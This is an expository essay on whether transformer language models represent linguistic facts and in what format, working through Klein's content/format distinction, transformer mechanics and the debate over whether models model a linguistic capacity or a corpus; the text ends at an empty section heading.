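# What transformers represent about language, and in what format

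## The two questions and the background they need

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Nobody writes a grammar into these models, yet they produce grammatical text, and linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what the models have learned. Part of the disagreement is over which facts about language a transformer's internal states represent, and what structure those states have.

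In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025), a philosopher at the Australian National University, distinguishes the content of a transformer's representations (what they are about) from their format (how they are structured). He accepts that transformers must in some sense represent facts about language, because the text they learn from guarantees it, but he thinks they do not share the format of our representations.

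In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table," the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the noun just before the verb, "cabinet", is singular. Someone who continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" has registered that the subject is plural. It is natural to say the same of a model that gives "are" a much higher probability than "is". The person and the model would then share this one piece of content.

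The reader and the model could still hold this information in different ways. Suppose the reader builds a tree, as most theories of syntax propose. In the tree, "to the cabinet" forms a phrase, the phrase attaches to "keys", and the whole subject takes its number from "keys". Suppose the model has only a running marker, a single value that switches to "plural" at the first noun, doesn't change at any noun after a preposition, and resets at the verb. Both would pick "are". But with the tree, one can also replace the whole subject with "they", or move "are" in front of it to make a question. The marker allows neither, because it doesn't record which words make up the subject. The marker is invented and far too crude for any real language model, but it shows that getting the verb right doesn't determine the format.

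### How a transformer predicts text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens are whole words. Words in other languages are often split into more pieces. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, shows a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens, including three for "Trägheit" (inertia). The examples below treat each word as one token.

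Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model given the context "so long and thanks for" might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

Training uses the same predictions. The program takes real text, runs the model on it, and scores each prediction by a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

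loss = −log P(next token | tokens so far)

If the text continues with "all", the loss in the example is about 0.82 (using natural logarithms). If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. An optimisation algorithm then changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make the loss slightly smaller, and repeats this throughout the training text. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Over a large body of text, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows each context. The loss has no separate term for subjects, verbs or plurals, so grammar affects it only by affecting which token comes next.

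In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) distinguish this stage, pretraining, from post-training, which uses example conversations and human ratings to turn the resulting "base model" into a chatbot. The argument that the data guarantee linguistic content is about pretraining.

Inside the transformer, each token position has a vector, a list of numbers. In the first GPT, the 2018 OpenAI model from which Klein draws his examples, each vector has 768 entries. The vector starts out the same wherever that token occurs. It then passes through a stack of layers (12 in that model), and each layer reads the current vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back. The residual stream is the set of vectors, one per position, that the layers read and add to. This picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,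 2021). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Klein concentrates on the residual stream because the weights stay fixed once training ends, so anything the model represents about the particular sentence it is processing has to be in these vectors.

A layer does two things. The second is the simpler: a small network processes each position's vector on its own and adds its output to that vector. The first, attention, is the only step that moves information between positions. From each vector the layer computes three new ones, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position *i* with the key at every position *j*, and turns the resulting scores into weights *a*<sub>ij</sub> that are positive and sum to one. It then adds to position *i* the weighted sum of the values:

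*x*<sub>i</sub> ← *x*<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>ij</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub>

(This leaves out some rescaling, and the fact that each layer runs several of these "attention heads" in parallel.) In the cabinet example, the model has to choose between "are" and "is" from the vector at "cabinet", the last position so far. That vector starts with no information about "keys". One way to get the verb right is for an attention head to give a large weight to the position of "keys", whose value carries the information that the noun is plural. Later layers can then use that information, now present at "cabinet", to raise the probability of "are".

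During training, the model makes a prediction at every position of a text at once. If the position of "cabinet" could attend to the next position, the model could copy the answer. Left-to-right models therefore apply a mask that sets the attention weight on every later position to zero. As a result, the vectors computed for "The keys to the cabinet" are the same whatever words follow. This is prefix invariance (Klein calls it substring invariance), and his argument about format depends heavily on it. Some transformers, such as BERT, have no such mask. Google trained BERT to fill in gaps in the middle of sentences, and every position in it can attend to every other. Textbooks call models like BERT "encoder-only" and left-to-right ones "decoder-only". Klein says he is writing about "encoder-only" transformers, but he means ones that predict the next token, and his main argument concerns those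 with a mask.

Finally, transformers need a way to represent word order. A weighted sum is the same whatever the order of its terms, so attention without a mask does not depend on word order. A network with such attention would compute the same vector for "cats" in "cats eat fish" and "fish eat cats". The 2017 design solves this by adding a second vector, called a positional encoding, to each token's starting vector. The positional encoding depends only on the token's position, so "cats" in first place and "cats" in third place start out different. Engineers have since devised many other schemes, which Klein treats as different implementations of this one.

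### A model of a capacity or a model of a corpus

Klein asks in his title what language models model, and he sorts the usual answers into two groups. According to the first, they model a linguistic capacity, and a model performs as it does because it has or simulates the abilities people used to write the training text. According to the second, they model a corpus of text without having or modelling the abilities that produced it. Klein's second group includes familiar put-downs such as "stochastic parrots" and Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web.

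Csaba Veres's *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) gives the second answer and proposes calling the systems "corpus models". His main evidence is that they also write working software. Programming languages have phrase-structure grammars by design, and networks still succeed at producing code, so their success with English is no evidence that English lacks a grammar. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a network that writes correct code has learned the programming language's grammar or found a way to do without it.

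Other critics go further and make a claim about structure part of their case. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, write that the models analyse "flattened" strings of words, much as the mathematician Andrei Markov counted vowels and consonants in Pushkin's verse in 1913. The human mind, they argue, recursively builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning. They conclude that the models are useless for linguistics. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call this argument the String Statistics Strawman. They answer that a system that learns from strings need not represent only strings, just as no one infers that children can represent only sound because they learn language from a stream of sound.

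Futrell and Mahowald have the stronger logical argument in this exchange, so whether a given network represents hierarchy is an empirical question. They think experiments on models' internals have shown that networks do represent it, in "an interesting and unexpected way", within a continuous geometry of vectors. They also grant that the models' implicit parses can be wrong and do not always generalise as people's do, so even these defenders do not claim that models represent linguistic structure exactly as speakers do.

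Researchers also disagree about how much the likeness in behaviour should count for. Philip Resnik, replying to an earlier article by Futrell and Mahowald, imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald expect more convergence than Resnik does, partly because artificial networks for vision resemble the visual system in striking ways. They concede that convergence might happen in theory but not in fact. The human side of the comparison is also disputed. Lupyan, in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), says that if a model uses language well without conforming to minimalist syntax (Noam Chomsky's current framework), that counts against minimalist syntax.

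Some people reject the choice between capacity and corpus. In *Modelling Language*, Grindrod (2024) argues that the models are best understood as models of a public language, the set of conventions that a community shares, and not of anything in a speaker's head. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) takes up the linguist Witold Mańczak's view that a language is the totality of its texts, so a good model of enough text is a model of the language. On either view, a language model could be an excellent model of English without sharing any format with English speakers.

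Grindrod also objects directly to the corpus answer. A perfect model of its training text would just reproduce that text. Engineers consider this a failure, called overfitting. They try to prevent it, and they test their models on text outside the training set. Fine-tuning then moves the model still further from the original corpus. These points count against anyone who uses "corpus" to mean the literal training files. I doubt they weaken Klein's view much, since Klein discusses models before fine-tuning and expects them to continue unseen fragments with more text of the same kind.

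Klein takes the corpus side, with an unusual argument based on format. Cognitive science, he says, shows that human language processing relies on supralinear formats, such as trees and graphs, which have more structure than a single fixed order. The transformer's design supports at most linear formats, which are like lists. He concludes that transformers do not process language as we do, and that they are better described as modeling the corpus, by emulating a step-by-step process that could have generated it. He rejects the quicker argument that a language model only predicts tokens and so cannot have any richer ability. Millière and Buckner call that argument the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does.

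He does not mean this as a dismissal. He compares it to convergent evolution, in which butterflies, hummingbirds and the honey possum all developed long tongues because of the flowers they feed on, not because of shared ancestry. He thinks we can similarly learn a lot from the success of transformers about how much structure written language contains, but little about how people produce it. He acknowledges that one could reverse the argument and conclude that people also manage with less structure than cognitive scientists suppose, but he rejects that conclusion because he finds the evidence for supralinear formats in people too strong.

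Klein's step from format to capacity is open to doubt. Someone could accept everything Klein says about lists and trees and still hold that having a linguistic capacity means being able to do certain things, whatever structures one uses to do them. Klein needs the stronger claim that a model of our capacity must work in something like our format. So it is better to settle the question of format separately, before concluding anything about whether the models "really" have language.

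### The two questions

Klein's paper is unfinished, as he acknowledges in a note dated 26 August 2025. The note explains that it had been a draft for a long time, that he stands by the general argument but is not entirely happy with the paper, and that he is archiving it in case other people refer to it. At the end of a passage on another subject, he grants in two sentences that a transformer has to represent something about language, including how sentences are structured and even how they are processed, and he says that this "is guaranteed by the surface data." He gives no argument for the claim, and he hardly needs one for his purposes, since he is conceding the point in order to move on to format. But the claim is strong, and some parts of it are more plausible than others. It is easy to believe that good prediction requires some sensitivity to plural subjects, but much less obvious that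 it requires a representation of how people process sentences.

The first question, about content, is whether learning to predict text well guarantees that a transformer's internal states represent linguistic facts, such as the fact that the subject of a sentence is plural. Answering it requires specifying which facts the guarantee covers, how good the prediction must be, and what a state must do, beyond varying with a fact, to count as representing it.

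The second question is about format. When a transformer and a person represent the same linguistic fact, do their representations support the same operations, and do those operations leave the same things unchanged? The system may build this format out of simpler parts, so knowing that a transformer contains only vectors does not answer the question, just as it would not help to know that a brain contains only neurons.

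## What content and format are

The content of a representation is what it is about, such as tomorrow's rain in a weather forecast, or the fact that a subject is plural. Philosophers disagree about what gives an internal state its content, but one can define format without taking a side. The vehicle is the physical or numerical item that carries the content, such as ink on a page, the firing of a group of neurons, or a vector of activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes a text.

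Only the properties of the physical item that affect the user of the representation, whether a person or another part of the same machine, belong to the vehicle. *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo, 2024) gives the example of a paper map, where the printed shapes and colours carry the content regardless of the type of paper. In a digital computer, the circuits treat a range of voltages as a 1, so the exact voltage makes no difference.

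Content and vehicle can vary separately. The marks "100" stand for one hundred in everyday notation and for four in binary, so one vehicle can carry two contents. The number four can also have "4" or "IV" as its vehicle. Format, or structure, is distinct from both content and vehicle. A "37" in ink and a "37" on a screen are different vehicles in the same format, because both support the same operations, such as adding column by column and carrying. "37" and "XXXVII" differ in format. Identifying a format means finding which operations the representation supports and what those operations leave unchanged.

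### The same content in different formats

The example of numerals comes from the vision scientist David Marr (1982), who defined a representation as a formal system for making certain kinds of information explicit. Arabic notation breaks thirty-seven into powers of ten, 3 × 10 + 7 × 1, while binary breaks it into powers of two, 32 + 4 + 1, which gives 100101. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic notation because they are written as a 1 followed by zeros, but recognizing a power of two takes some work. In binary, powers of two have this simple form (sixty-four is 1000000), and powers of ten are harder to recognize. Adding a zero to the end of a whole number multiplies it by ten in Arabic notation but only doubles it in binary, where 1001010 is seventy-four. Roman numerals have no place values, so they allow neither shortcut, and multiplying XXXVII by XII is hard. According to Marr,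 any notation makes some information explicit at the expense of other information, which may be quite hard to recover.

Marr describes a supermarket cash register at three levels: what it computes and why, which representation and algorithm it uses, and what physical machinery does the work. At the middle level, the choice of notation affects which methods are available. Addition itself belongs to the top level, and 3 + 4 equals 4 + 3 in any notation. A customer who notices that the total never depends on the order of the shopping has learned something about the computation, but not whether the register works in decimal or binary. Klein places format at Marr's middle level and wants to infer it from invariants, things that stay the same, at the top level, which he says is sometimes possible. It isn't always possible because many formats can share an invariant, as decimal and binary do here.

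A subway map and a written description can contain the same information about which stations are next to each other. To plan a route on the map, a traveller finds the station and looks at the lines leaving it. With the description ("The red line runs from Park to Market to Harbour. The blue line runs from..."), the traveller has to search the text for every other mention of each station. Klein adds that the text would be the better choice for legislation.

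Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, give a general account of such differences. They call two representations informationally equivalent if each could be constructed from the other, and computationally equivalent if, in addition, the same inferences are quick and easy to make from both. In a sentential representation, the items form a single sequence, which a reader may have to search from the top to find a fact. A diagrammatic representation indexes items by their location in a plane, so facts needed together are often in one place. This helps only people who know how to use the diagram. Larkin and Simon mention physics professors' common complaint that students refuse to draw diagrams, and suggest that diagrams are largely useless to students who have not learned to make inferences from them.

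Image files differ in the same way. A vector image, such as an .svg file, describes shapes, for example a circle with a certain centre and radius. A bitmap gives the colour of every square in a fine grid. To enlarge the vector image tenfold, a program multiplies the radius by ten, and the edge stays smooth. To enlarge the bitmap, it has to fill in new squares by guesswork, and the result is blurred or jagged. But a bitmap is better for retouching a photograph, where the user wants to change the colour of one spot. ("Vector image" is a term from computer graphics. It has nothing to do with vectors of activations.)

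In most of these cases the less convenient format still allows the operation but makes it harder. One can multiply in Roman numerals, and one can find a route in a page of prose. This is a problem for any definition of format in terms of operations. In *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, a study of Simon's work, Waszek (2023) imagines a university that switches from shelving student files by student number to shelving them by name. The files contain the same information either way. Under the old system, the archivists find a numbered file at once, but they have to search the whole basement if a student has forgotten the number. Under the new one, they find names quickly, but they have to make room in the middle of a shelf for each new file.

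An operation should count as supported only if the system can perform it with a reasonable amount of work, without first rebuilding the representation in another form. If the operation only had to be possible, the two archives would have the same format, since an archivist could eventually find any file in either. Waszek argues that Simon's account comes down to characterising a representation by the operations that are fast. Klein's definition doesn't mention speed, but it needs some condition of this kind.

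### Klein's definition: operations and invariants

Klein takes his examples from computer science because programmers define formats without mentioning content. A list is an ordered sequence of items, whatever the items are and whether or not they stand for anything. Klein calls formats like this "bare". "Victoria, Green Park, Oxford Circus" is a list of London Underground stations, and "milk, eggs, bread" is a list of groceries. Their contents differ, but they have the same format, so one can take the second item of either list, add an item at the end, reverse it or sort it alphabetically.

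Whether a reordered list is still accurate depends on its content. Reversing the stations gives the return journey. Sorting them alphabetically gives Green Park, Oxford Circus, Victoria, but no train on the line stops at them in that order. The grocery list is still accurate after sorting because the shopper never used its order. In effect, the shopper is using the list as a set, a collection without order.

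Klein contrasts lists and sets by what one can do with them. A program can go through a list in order or sort it, but it makes no sense to sort a set. Adding an item to a list puts it in a particular place and always produces a new list, so adding "milk" to the end of "milk, eggs, bread" gives "milk, eggs, bread, milk". Adding "milk" to the set of the same three items changes nothing. Lists and sets also have invariants, which are things one can count on to stay the same. For example, adding an item to the end of a list never changes the order of the earlier ones. Klein proposes that the core operations and their invariants together define a bare format.

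His main illustration is the pair. In *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, a programming textbook from 1996, Abelson and colleagues introduce pairs through three operations with odd historical names. The operation cons glues two objects together, car returns the first of them, and cdr (pronounced "could-er") returns the second. They have to satisfy one condition:

if *z* = cons(*x*, *y*), then car(*z*) = *x* and cdr(*z*) = *y*

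Any three operations that meet this condition will do, however they store the two objects. Abelson and colleagues give a version of cons that uses no data structure. It returns a procedure that gives back *x* when called with 0 and *y* when called with 1. In an exercise in the same chapter, the student stores two whole numbers *a* and *b* as the single number 2<sup>a</sup> × 3<sup>b</sup>. The pair (3, 2) becomes 8 × 9 = 72. To get the pair back, one counts how many times in a row 72 can be divided by 2 without a remainder (three) and does the same for 3 (two).

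A program can therefore use the number 72 in two formats. If 72 is a whole number, adding one gives 73. If it is a pair, adding one makes no sense, because 73 is prime and doesn't encode any pair. Swapping the two members of the pair turns 72 into 108 (2<sup>2</sup> × 3<sup>3</sup>), which would be a strange thing to do to an ordinary number. The only way to tell which format the program is using is to look at what the rest of the program does with the 72.

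### Building one format out of another

A graph, in the mathematical sense, consists of points and the lines that join them, which programmers call nodes and edges. Klein's example of a graph in software is NetworkX, a package for the programming language Python, which builds graphs out of dictionaries. A dictionary is a lookup table: given a key, it returns a value. The documentation page *Nodes and Edges* shows a graph in which A is joined to B and B to C. Leaving out some brackets, the package stores it like this:

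- A: B
- B: A, C
- C: B

Each edge appears twice, and the two entries have to agree. The package's operation for adding an edge writes both entries and creates any missing node. The developers of NetworkX warn users not to change the tables directly, because this may leave the graph inconsistent. If someone deleted C only from B's entry, C's entry would still list B as a neighbour.

So a graph takes both the tables and the operations that keep them consistent. Klein calls a format built this way, from one or more simpler formats with new operations and new guarantees, a derived format. Once in place, it works just like a basic one. Waszek's archivists could build one by leaving the files in number order and keeping an alphabetical index of names. The administrators upstairs only send down requests, so they couldn't tell it from a basic format. Klein thinks that if brains contain maps, the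 map-like format is probably derived too, from the more basic operations of cortical neurons.

Suppose someone draws the graph of A, B and C on a whiteboard and photographs it. The photograph contains all the information in the graph, but a photo editor offers operations such as cropping, brightening and rotating. Cropping can leave a line with a node at only one end, which is impossible in a graph, and no operation adds an edge while ensuring that both ends meet a node. Klein concludes that a picture of a graph is not a graph. A program could construct a graph from the photograph, but then the graph would be the program's output, not the photograph.

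This argument seems to prove too much, since a printed subway map is also a picture, and people find their way with it. They can do so because they supply the operations, such as following a line, counting stops and changing trains. Larkin and Simon likewise place the data structure on paper and the procedures that operate on it in the problem solver's memory. A format therefore belongs to a representation together with the system that uses it. The whiteboard photograph can work as a graph for a person and as a grid of colours for a photo editor. Similarly, if a researcher can reconstruct a tree from a transformer's activations, the activations contain the information, but the transformer represents it as a tree only if its later layers can use it as one.

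Klein groups formats into three families according to how much order they guarantee.

| Family | Order among the items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sublinear | None | a single number, a set, a dictionary |
| Linear | One strict order | a list |
| Supralinear | More structure than one order | a grid, a tree, a graph |

A format can be supralinear for several reasons. It may have more than one ordering, as a grid has both rows and columns. Its ordering may be partial, as in a family tree, which places mothers above daughters but doesn't rank cousins. Or different operations may apply to different parts of it.

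The family of the basic format doesn't limit what one can build from it. Dictionaries are sublinear and graphs are supralinear, yet NetworkX builds graphs out of dictionaries. Similarly, one can write a tree as a string of characters in a single fixed order:

[[the keys] [to [the cabinet]]]

A program that matches up the brackets can extract "to the cabinet" as a unit or replace the whole phrase with "they", but a program that only reads the same string one character at a time can do neither. Klein accepts that simple formats can support richer ones, but argues that transformers seem to lack the operations needed to build the richer formats.

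### Does a format come with a kind of content?

Klein points out that, in everyday use, something is a map partly because it represents places, even if the map is wrong or the island on it is fictional. The word "map" therefore names both a format and a kind of content, so someone who says that an animal has a map in its head is also saying something about what the animal represents. Klein prefers bare formats because they don't specify content.

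Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo agree that format should be independent of content, and they apply the point to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. These cells are in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Many neuroscientists call the system they belong to a "cognitive map", but Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo think the comparison with maps is misleading. Nearness between places corresponds to the cells' tendency to activate each other, not to their closeness in the hippocampus. This tendency is probabilistic, unlike anything on a printed map. There is also evidence that the same system helps with tasks that aren't about space, such as judging "distances" between concepts. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo therefore describe the format without mentioning places, as a partially connected array of vehicles that influence each other probabilistically.

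Their general definition resembles Klein's but starts from the vehicles. A format is a "computational profile", which consists of the values each vehicle can take and the limits that one vehicle's value places on the others. They compare this to the joints of an action figure. Figures differ in which limbs move, how many positions each limb can take, and whether moving one leg also moves the other.

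Comparisons with familiar diagrams can still be useful at the start of an inquiry. Female baboons track a hierarchy that ranks families, and individuals within each family. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp has proposed that they represent it in something like a tree diagram. If a family of four rises above a family of five, twenty facts of the form "X outranks Y" change. An animal that stored each fact separately would have to update all twenty, while one with a tree would only have to move a branch. Camp also favors the tree because it is less powerful than a language. If baboons had language-like representations, it would be puzzling that they show so little of that power in other tasks. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo accept this kind of reasoning as a first sketch, which researchers should expect to revise heavily as they learn more about the vehicles.

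The two accounts differ over borderline cases. For Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo, formats have fuzzy boundaries, and researchers can draw them more coarsely or more finely depending on what they want to explain. Klein's families depend on guarantees, which must hold without exception. A network that kept phrases together in short sentences but not in long ones would have no obvious place in Klein's scheme, but on the other account its format could be a good deal like a tree. Such a network is a real possibility. In a later article, *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani cite work indicating that neural networks can come close to combining parts into wholes through many soft constraints, without explicit symbols or rules. They think this structure has no clear counterpart among sentences, pictures and maps. If so, asking whether a transformer's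 format is a list or a tree may be too narrow.

John Haugeland rejects the assumption, shared by these accounts, that a sentence and a picture can have the same content and differ only in how they represent it. In *Representational Genera* (1991), he sorts representations into very broad kinds, or genera. Natural languages, logical calculi and programming languages belong to the logical genus, while pictures, maps and scale models belong to the iconic genus. He says that these genera differ in what they represent.

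The philosopher Martin Roth, in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, quotes Haugeland's example of the sentence "The Earth is round" and a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background. The sentence picks out an object and ascribes a property to it. The silhouette does neither, and its content is just a pattern of light and dark from a certain viewpoint. The sentence would still be true if the Earth were transparent, but the silhouette would no longer be accurate. For the same reason, Haugeland denies that one can turn a written description into a picture by photographing the page. The photograph records the description, and a reader can recover the text from it, but it doesn't represent what the description represents. (Klein refers to this distinction between recording and representing when he says that a picture of a graph is not a graph.)

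On this view, maps and sentences have different kinds of content, so the same content can't appear in both. That would be a problem for anyone who claims that people and transformers share content but not format. Haugeland considered whether distributed representations, which are spread over many units of a neural network, form a genus with its own kind of content. A transformer's vectors are distributed representations.

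Much depends on what Haugeland means by "content". In a 1997 footnote, which Roth also quotes, he says that he means the represented object itself, as the representation presents it, and he grants that this usage is not entirely standard. One reader of Roth's post replies that if content is just what a representation refers to, a picture and a sentence can represent the same objects and properties. Another suggests a continuum from scale models through photographs, drawings and the London Underground map to sentences, with less detail at each step. On that view, an image and a sentence can overlap in content, because the image conveys what the sentence does and much more. In any case, the question about transformers needs only a narrow notion of content. A person and a model can both represent that a subject is plural, even if they differ in everything else they represent about the sentence.

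### Two ways to read a vector, and two meanings of "linear"

The vector (3, 4) might give a location three blocks east and four blocks north of a station. Rotating the map's axes would change both numbers but leave the straight-line distance to the station at five blocks. The same vector might instead be an inventory of three apples and four pears. Adding two inventories makes sense, and adding a pear doesn't change the number of apples. But rotating an inventory would turn apples partly into pears, and its "distance" of five would mean nothing. The vehicle, the pair of numbers, is the same in both cases, but the format differs because the operations and invariants do.

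A transformer's vectors can be used in at least as many ways. A vector with 768 entries could serve as a single point, where only its distances from other points matter. It could also serve as a record with separate slots, such as one for whether the subject is plural and one for the tense, and a slot might be spread over many entries. Which format the vector has depends on what the later layers compute from it. We can't tell from the entries alone, just as we can't tell from 72 alone whether it represents a pair.

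Klein's argument is about how the vectors at different positions in the text relate to one another. Each vector is a list of 768 numbers, but that doesn't make a transformer's format list-like in his sense, because the order of the numbers is arbitrary and has nothing to do with the order of the words.

"Linear" can also mislead. When Klein calls a format linear, he means that its parts stand in one fixed order. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks call a property linearly decodable if they can read it off the activations with a weighted sum. Neither implies the other. One can store the graph of A, B and C as a grid, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes:

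| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This is a supralinear format, yet the number of neighbours B has is linearly decodable. It is the sum of the row for B, which is a weighted sum of the nine numbers with a weight of one on that row and zero everywhere else.

An ordered pair of switches, each either 0 or 1, is the opposite case. Its format is as linear as a list, but no weighted sum reveals whether exactly one switch is on. The sum would have to be higher for (1, 0) and (0, 1) than for (0, 0) and (1, 1). With weights *u* and *v*, the first two sums are *u* and *v*, and the last two are 0 and *u* + *v*. Both pairs add up to *u* + *v*, so the first two sums can't both be higher than the last two. Likewise, reading a word's depth in a parse tree off a transformer's activations with a weighted sum shows neither that the transformer's format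 is a list nor that it is a tree.

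## The argument that training on language guarantees linguistic distinctions

Klein says that the surface data guarantee that transformers represent facts about language, but he does not say why. The following argument is a reconstruction of what could support the claim:

1. Linguistic facts, such as whether a subject is plural, change which continuations of a text are likely.
2. Training drives the model's probabilities towards those of the text.
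3. A model that predicts correctly must be in different internal states after contexts that make different continuations likely.

So the model's internal states distinguish the linguistic facts. This conclusion leaves open whether those distinctions amount to representations.

### What the loss rewards

To illustrate step 1 with one linguistic fact, suppose that only "is" or "are" can follow the contexts "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". In the text, "are" follows the first with probability 0.97 and the second with probability 0.03, since writers sometimes make mistakes.

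For step 2, let *p* be the probabilities in the text after some context and *q* the model's probabilities. The model's average loss in that context is −Σ *p* log *q*, which splits into two parts:

loss = H(*p*) + KL(*p*||*q*)

H(*p*) = −Σ *p* log *p* is the entropy, the uncertainty in the text itself. KL(*p*||*q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. With logarithms to base 2, both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In the example, H(*p*) is 0.19 bits in either context. The entropy does not depend on the model, so training can lower the average loss only by bringing *q* closer to *p*.

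Suppose that the model is in the same state after both contexts, so it must give "are" the same probability in both. If the contexts are equally frequent, the best probability is 0.5, which gives a loss of one bit per occurrence. A model that distinguishes them can reduce the loss to 0.19 bits. Merging the contexts therefore adds about 0.81 bits of loss per occurrence.

### Which states have to differ

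In a transformer, the prediction for the next token depends only on the final vector at the last position. If that vector were the same at "cabinet" in both contexts, the model would give "are" the same probability in both. But later predictions can also draw on earlier positions, through attention. In the shorter contexts "The keys to the" and "The key to the", much the same nouns are likely to come next, so the vector at the second "the" could be identical in both. The model could still predict the right verb two words later, because an attention head at "cabinet" can copy the subject's number from the position of "keys" or "key".

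So the "state" in step 3 has to be the set of vectors at all positions in every layer, written *S*(*c*) for a context *c*. Because of prefix invariance, later tokens never change *S*(*c*), so the probability that the model gives to any continuation *w* depends only on *S*(*c*) and *w*. If *S*(*c*) and *S*(*c*′) are the same, the model gives every continuation the same probability after *c* as after *c*′. If those probabilities are also correct, every continuation is as probable in the text after *c* as after *c*′, which means the two contexts are predictively equivalent. A model that predicts correctly is therefore in different states after any two contexts that are not predictively equivalent, as step 3 claims.

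The proof is valid, but it establishes less about transformers than it seems to, because *S*(*c*) includes the starting vectors of the tokens, which already differ between "keys" and "key". Even an untrained transformer is therefore in different states after the two contexts. The conclusion is more substantial for a recurrent network, an older design that reads one word at a time and carries everything forward in a single vector. That vector must differ between any two contexts that are not predictively equivalent.

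For a transformer, the more demanding version of the argument applies only to the last position. Whenever two contexts differ in their next-token probabilities, the final vector there has to differ too. The vector at "cabinet" starts out the same in both contexts, so the trained model must have brought in something from the position of "keys" or "key". This version is not trivial, but it covers a linguistic fact only when that fact affects the next token. In practice the vectors can hold more. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues found belief states, which are an ideal observer's probabilities for the hidden states of the process that produced the data. These belief states carry information about the entire future.

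No real model predicts perfectly, so the argument also needs a version for imperfect ones. Suppose a model's average loss is within ε bits per token of the entropy. Since KL divergence is never negative, no context can offset the excess loss from another. The model must therefore distinguish any two contexts if merging them would add more than ε to the average loss. If the two cabinet contexts together make up one token in 10,000, merging them adds only 0.00008 bits per token. A model whose loss is 0.001 bits per token above the entropy could be merging this pair and eleven others like it.

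### Facts that leave no trace in text

Step 1 fails for any linguistic fact that makes no difference to which sentences people write. Consider two analyses of the same phrase:

[the [keys [to the cabinet]]]

[[the keys] [to the cabinet]]

Suppose two grammars of English differ only in the structures they assign to sentences, and give every sentence the same probability. No amount of text could then be evidence for one over the other, and a perfect predictor would not need to be in different states depending on which is correct. Linguists call such grammars weakly equivalent, because they generate the same strings of words, but not strongly equivalent, because the structures differ.

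Many structural differences show up in text. Writers usually join phrases with phrases, as in "the keys to the cabinet and to the drawer", so the distribution of "and" provides much evidence about which words form a unit. But linguists may also choose between grammars on grounds other than the text of one language, and training on that text doesn't guarantee that a model will represent distinctions drawn that way. Grindrod reports an objection of this kind by Dupre, who distinguishes speakers' competence (the grammar in their heads) from their performance (what they say). Linguists have reason to treat some ordinary utterances, such as "You're going where?" and "Had lunch at Franky's earlier", as learned exceptions to English grammar. They also draw on evidence from other languages, neurobiology and evolution. English training text gives a model only performance data, with the exceptions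 mixed in.

Bolhuis and colleagues go further and argue that strings are the wrong object of study, because the structures of thought the mind builds "may or may not be externalizable". A structure that never reaches speech or writing can't affect the probability of the next word. They add that children go through stages of using constructions that the adults around them don't use, so a child's grammar isn't a summary of what the child has heard.

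Futrell and Mahowald use the name String Statistics Strawman for the argument that language models do not model language because they are statistical models trained on strings. The argument goes back to Chomsky's 1957 work, after which linguists took it as settled that string statistics are not enough to characterise language. Futrell and Mahowald reply that Chomsky's point was about simple models that could not separate what is grammatical from what is frequent. A probabilistic grammar that builds trees is both statistical and hierarchical, and grammar induction researchers have shown that a system can learn hidden hierarchical structure from strings.

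The cabinet example shows why the old result doesn't carry over to transformers. A Markov model that uses only the last two words has the same input, "the cabinet", in both contexts. It therefore merges them and incurs a 0.81-bit penalty each time, however much text it is trained on. A transformer can attend to "keys", so its design doesn't force it to merge the two contexts. This answers the claim that a model trained on strings can't represent anything else, but not the claim that some linguistic structure never affects the strings. Bolhuis and colleagues could be right about the second claim, in which case the guarantee would cover less of what they call language, but the rest of the argument would still hold.

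Bolhuis and colleagues also argue from impossible languages, which are artificial languages whose rules depend on the linear order of words and which, they say, children can't acquire. Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, reported in 2024 that language models learn English better than impossible variants of it. Bolhuis and colleagues side with a critic, Bowers, who objects that the models did worst on randomly shuffled words, which are not a language. They also cite two papers in which models did about as well on reversed English as on normal English. Something like this follows from step 2. A whole text has the same entropy forwards and backwards, so an ideal predictor would have the same total loss on both. Success with reversed English is therefore no evidence that a model trained on normal English misses its grammar. It does suggest that whatever the training guarantees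 has little to do with the particular abilities of human learners.

### Finite data and rare facts

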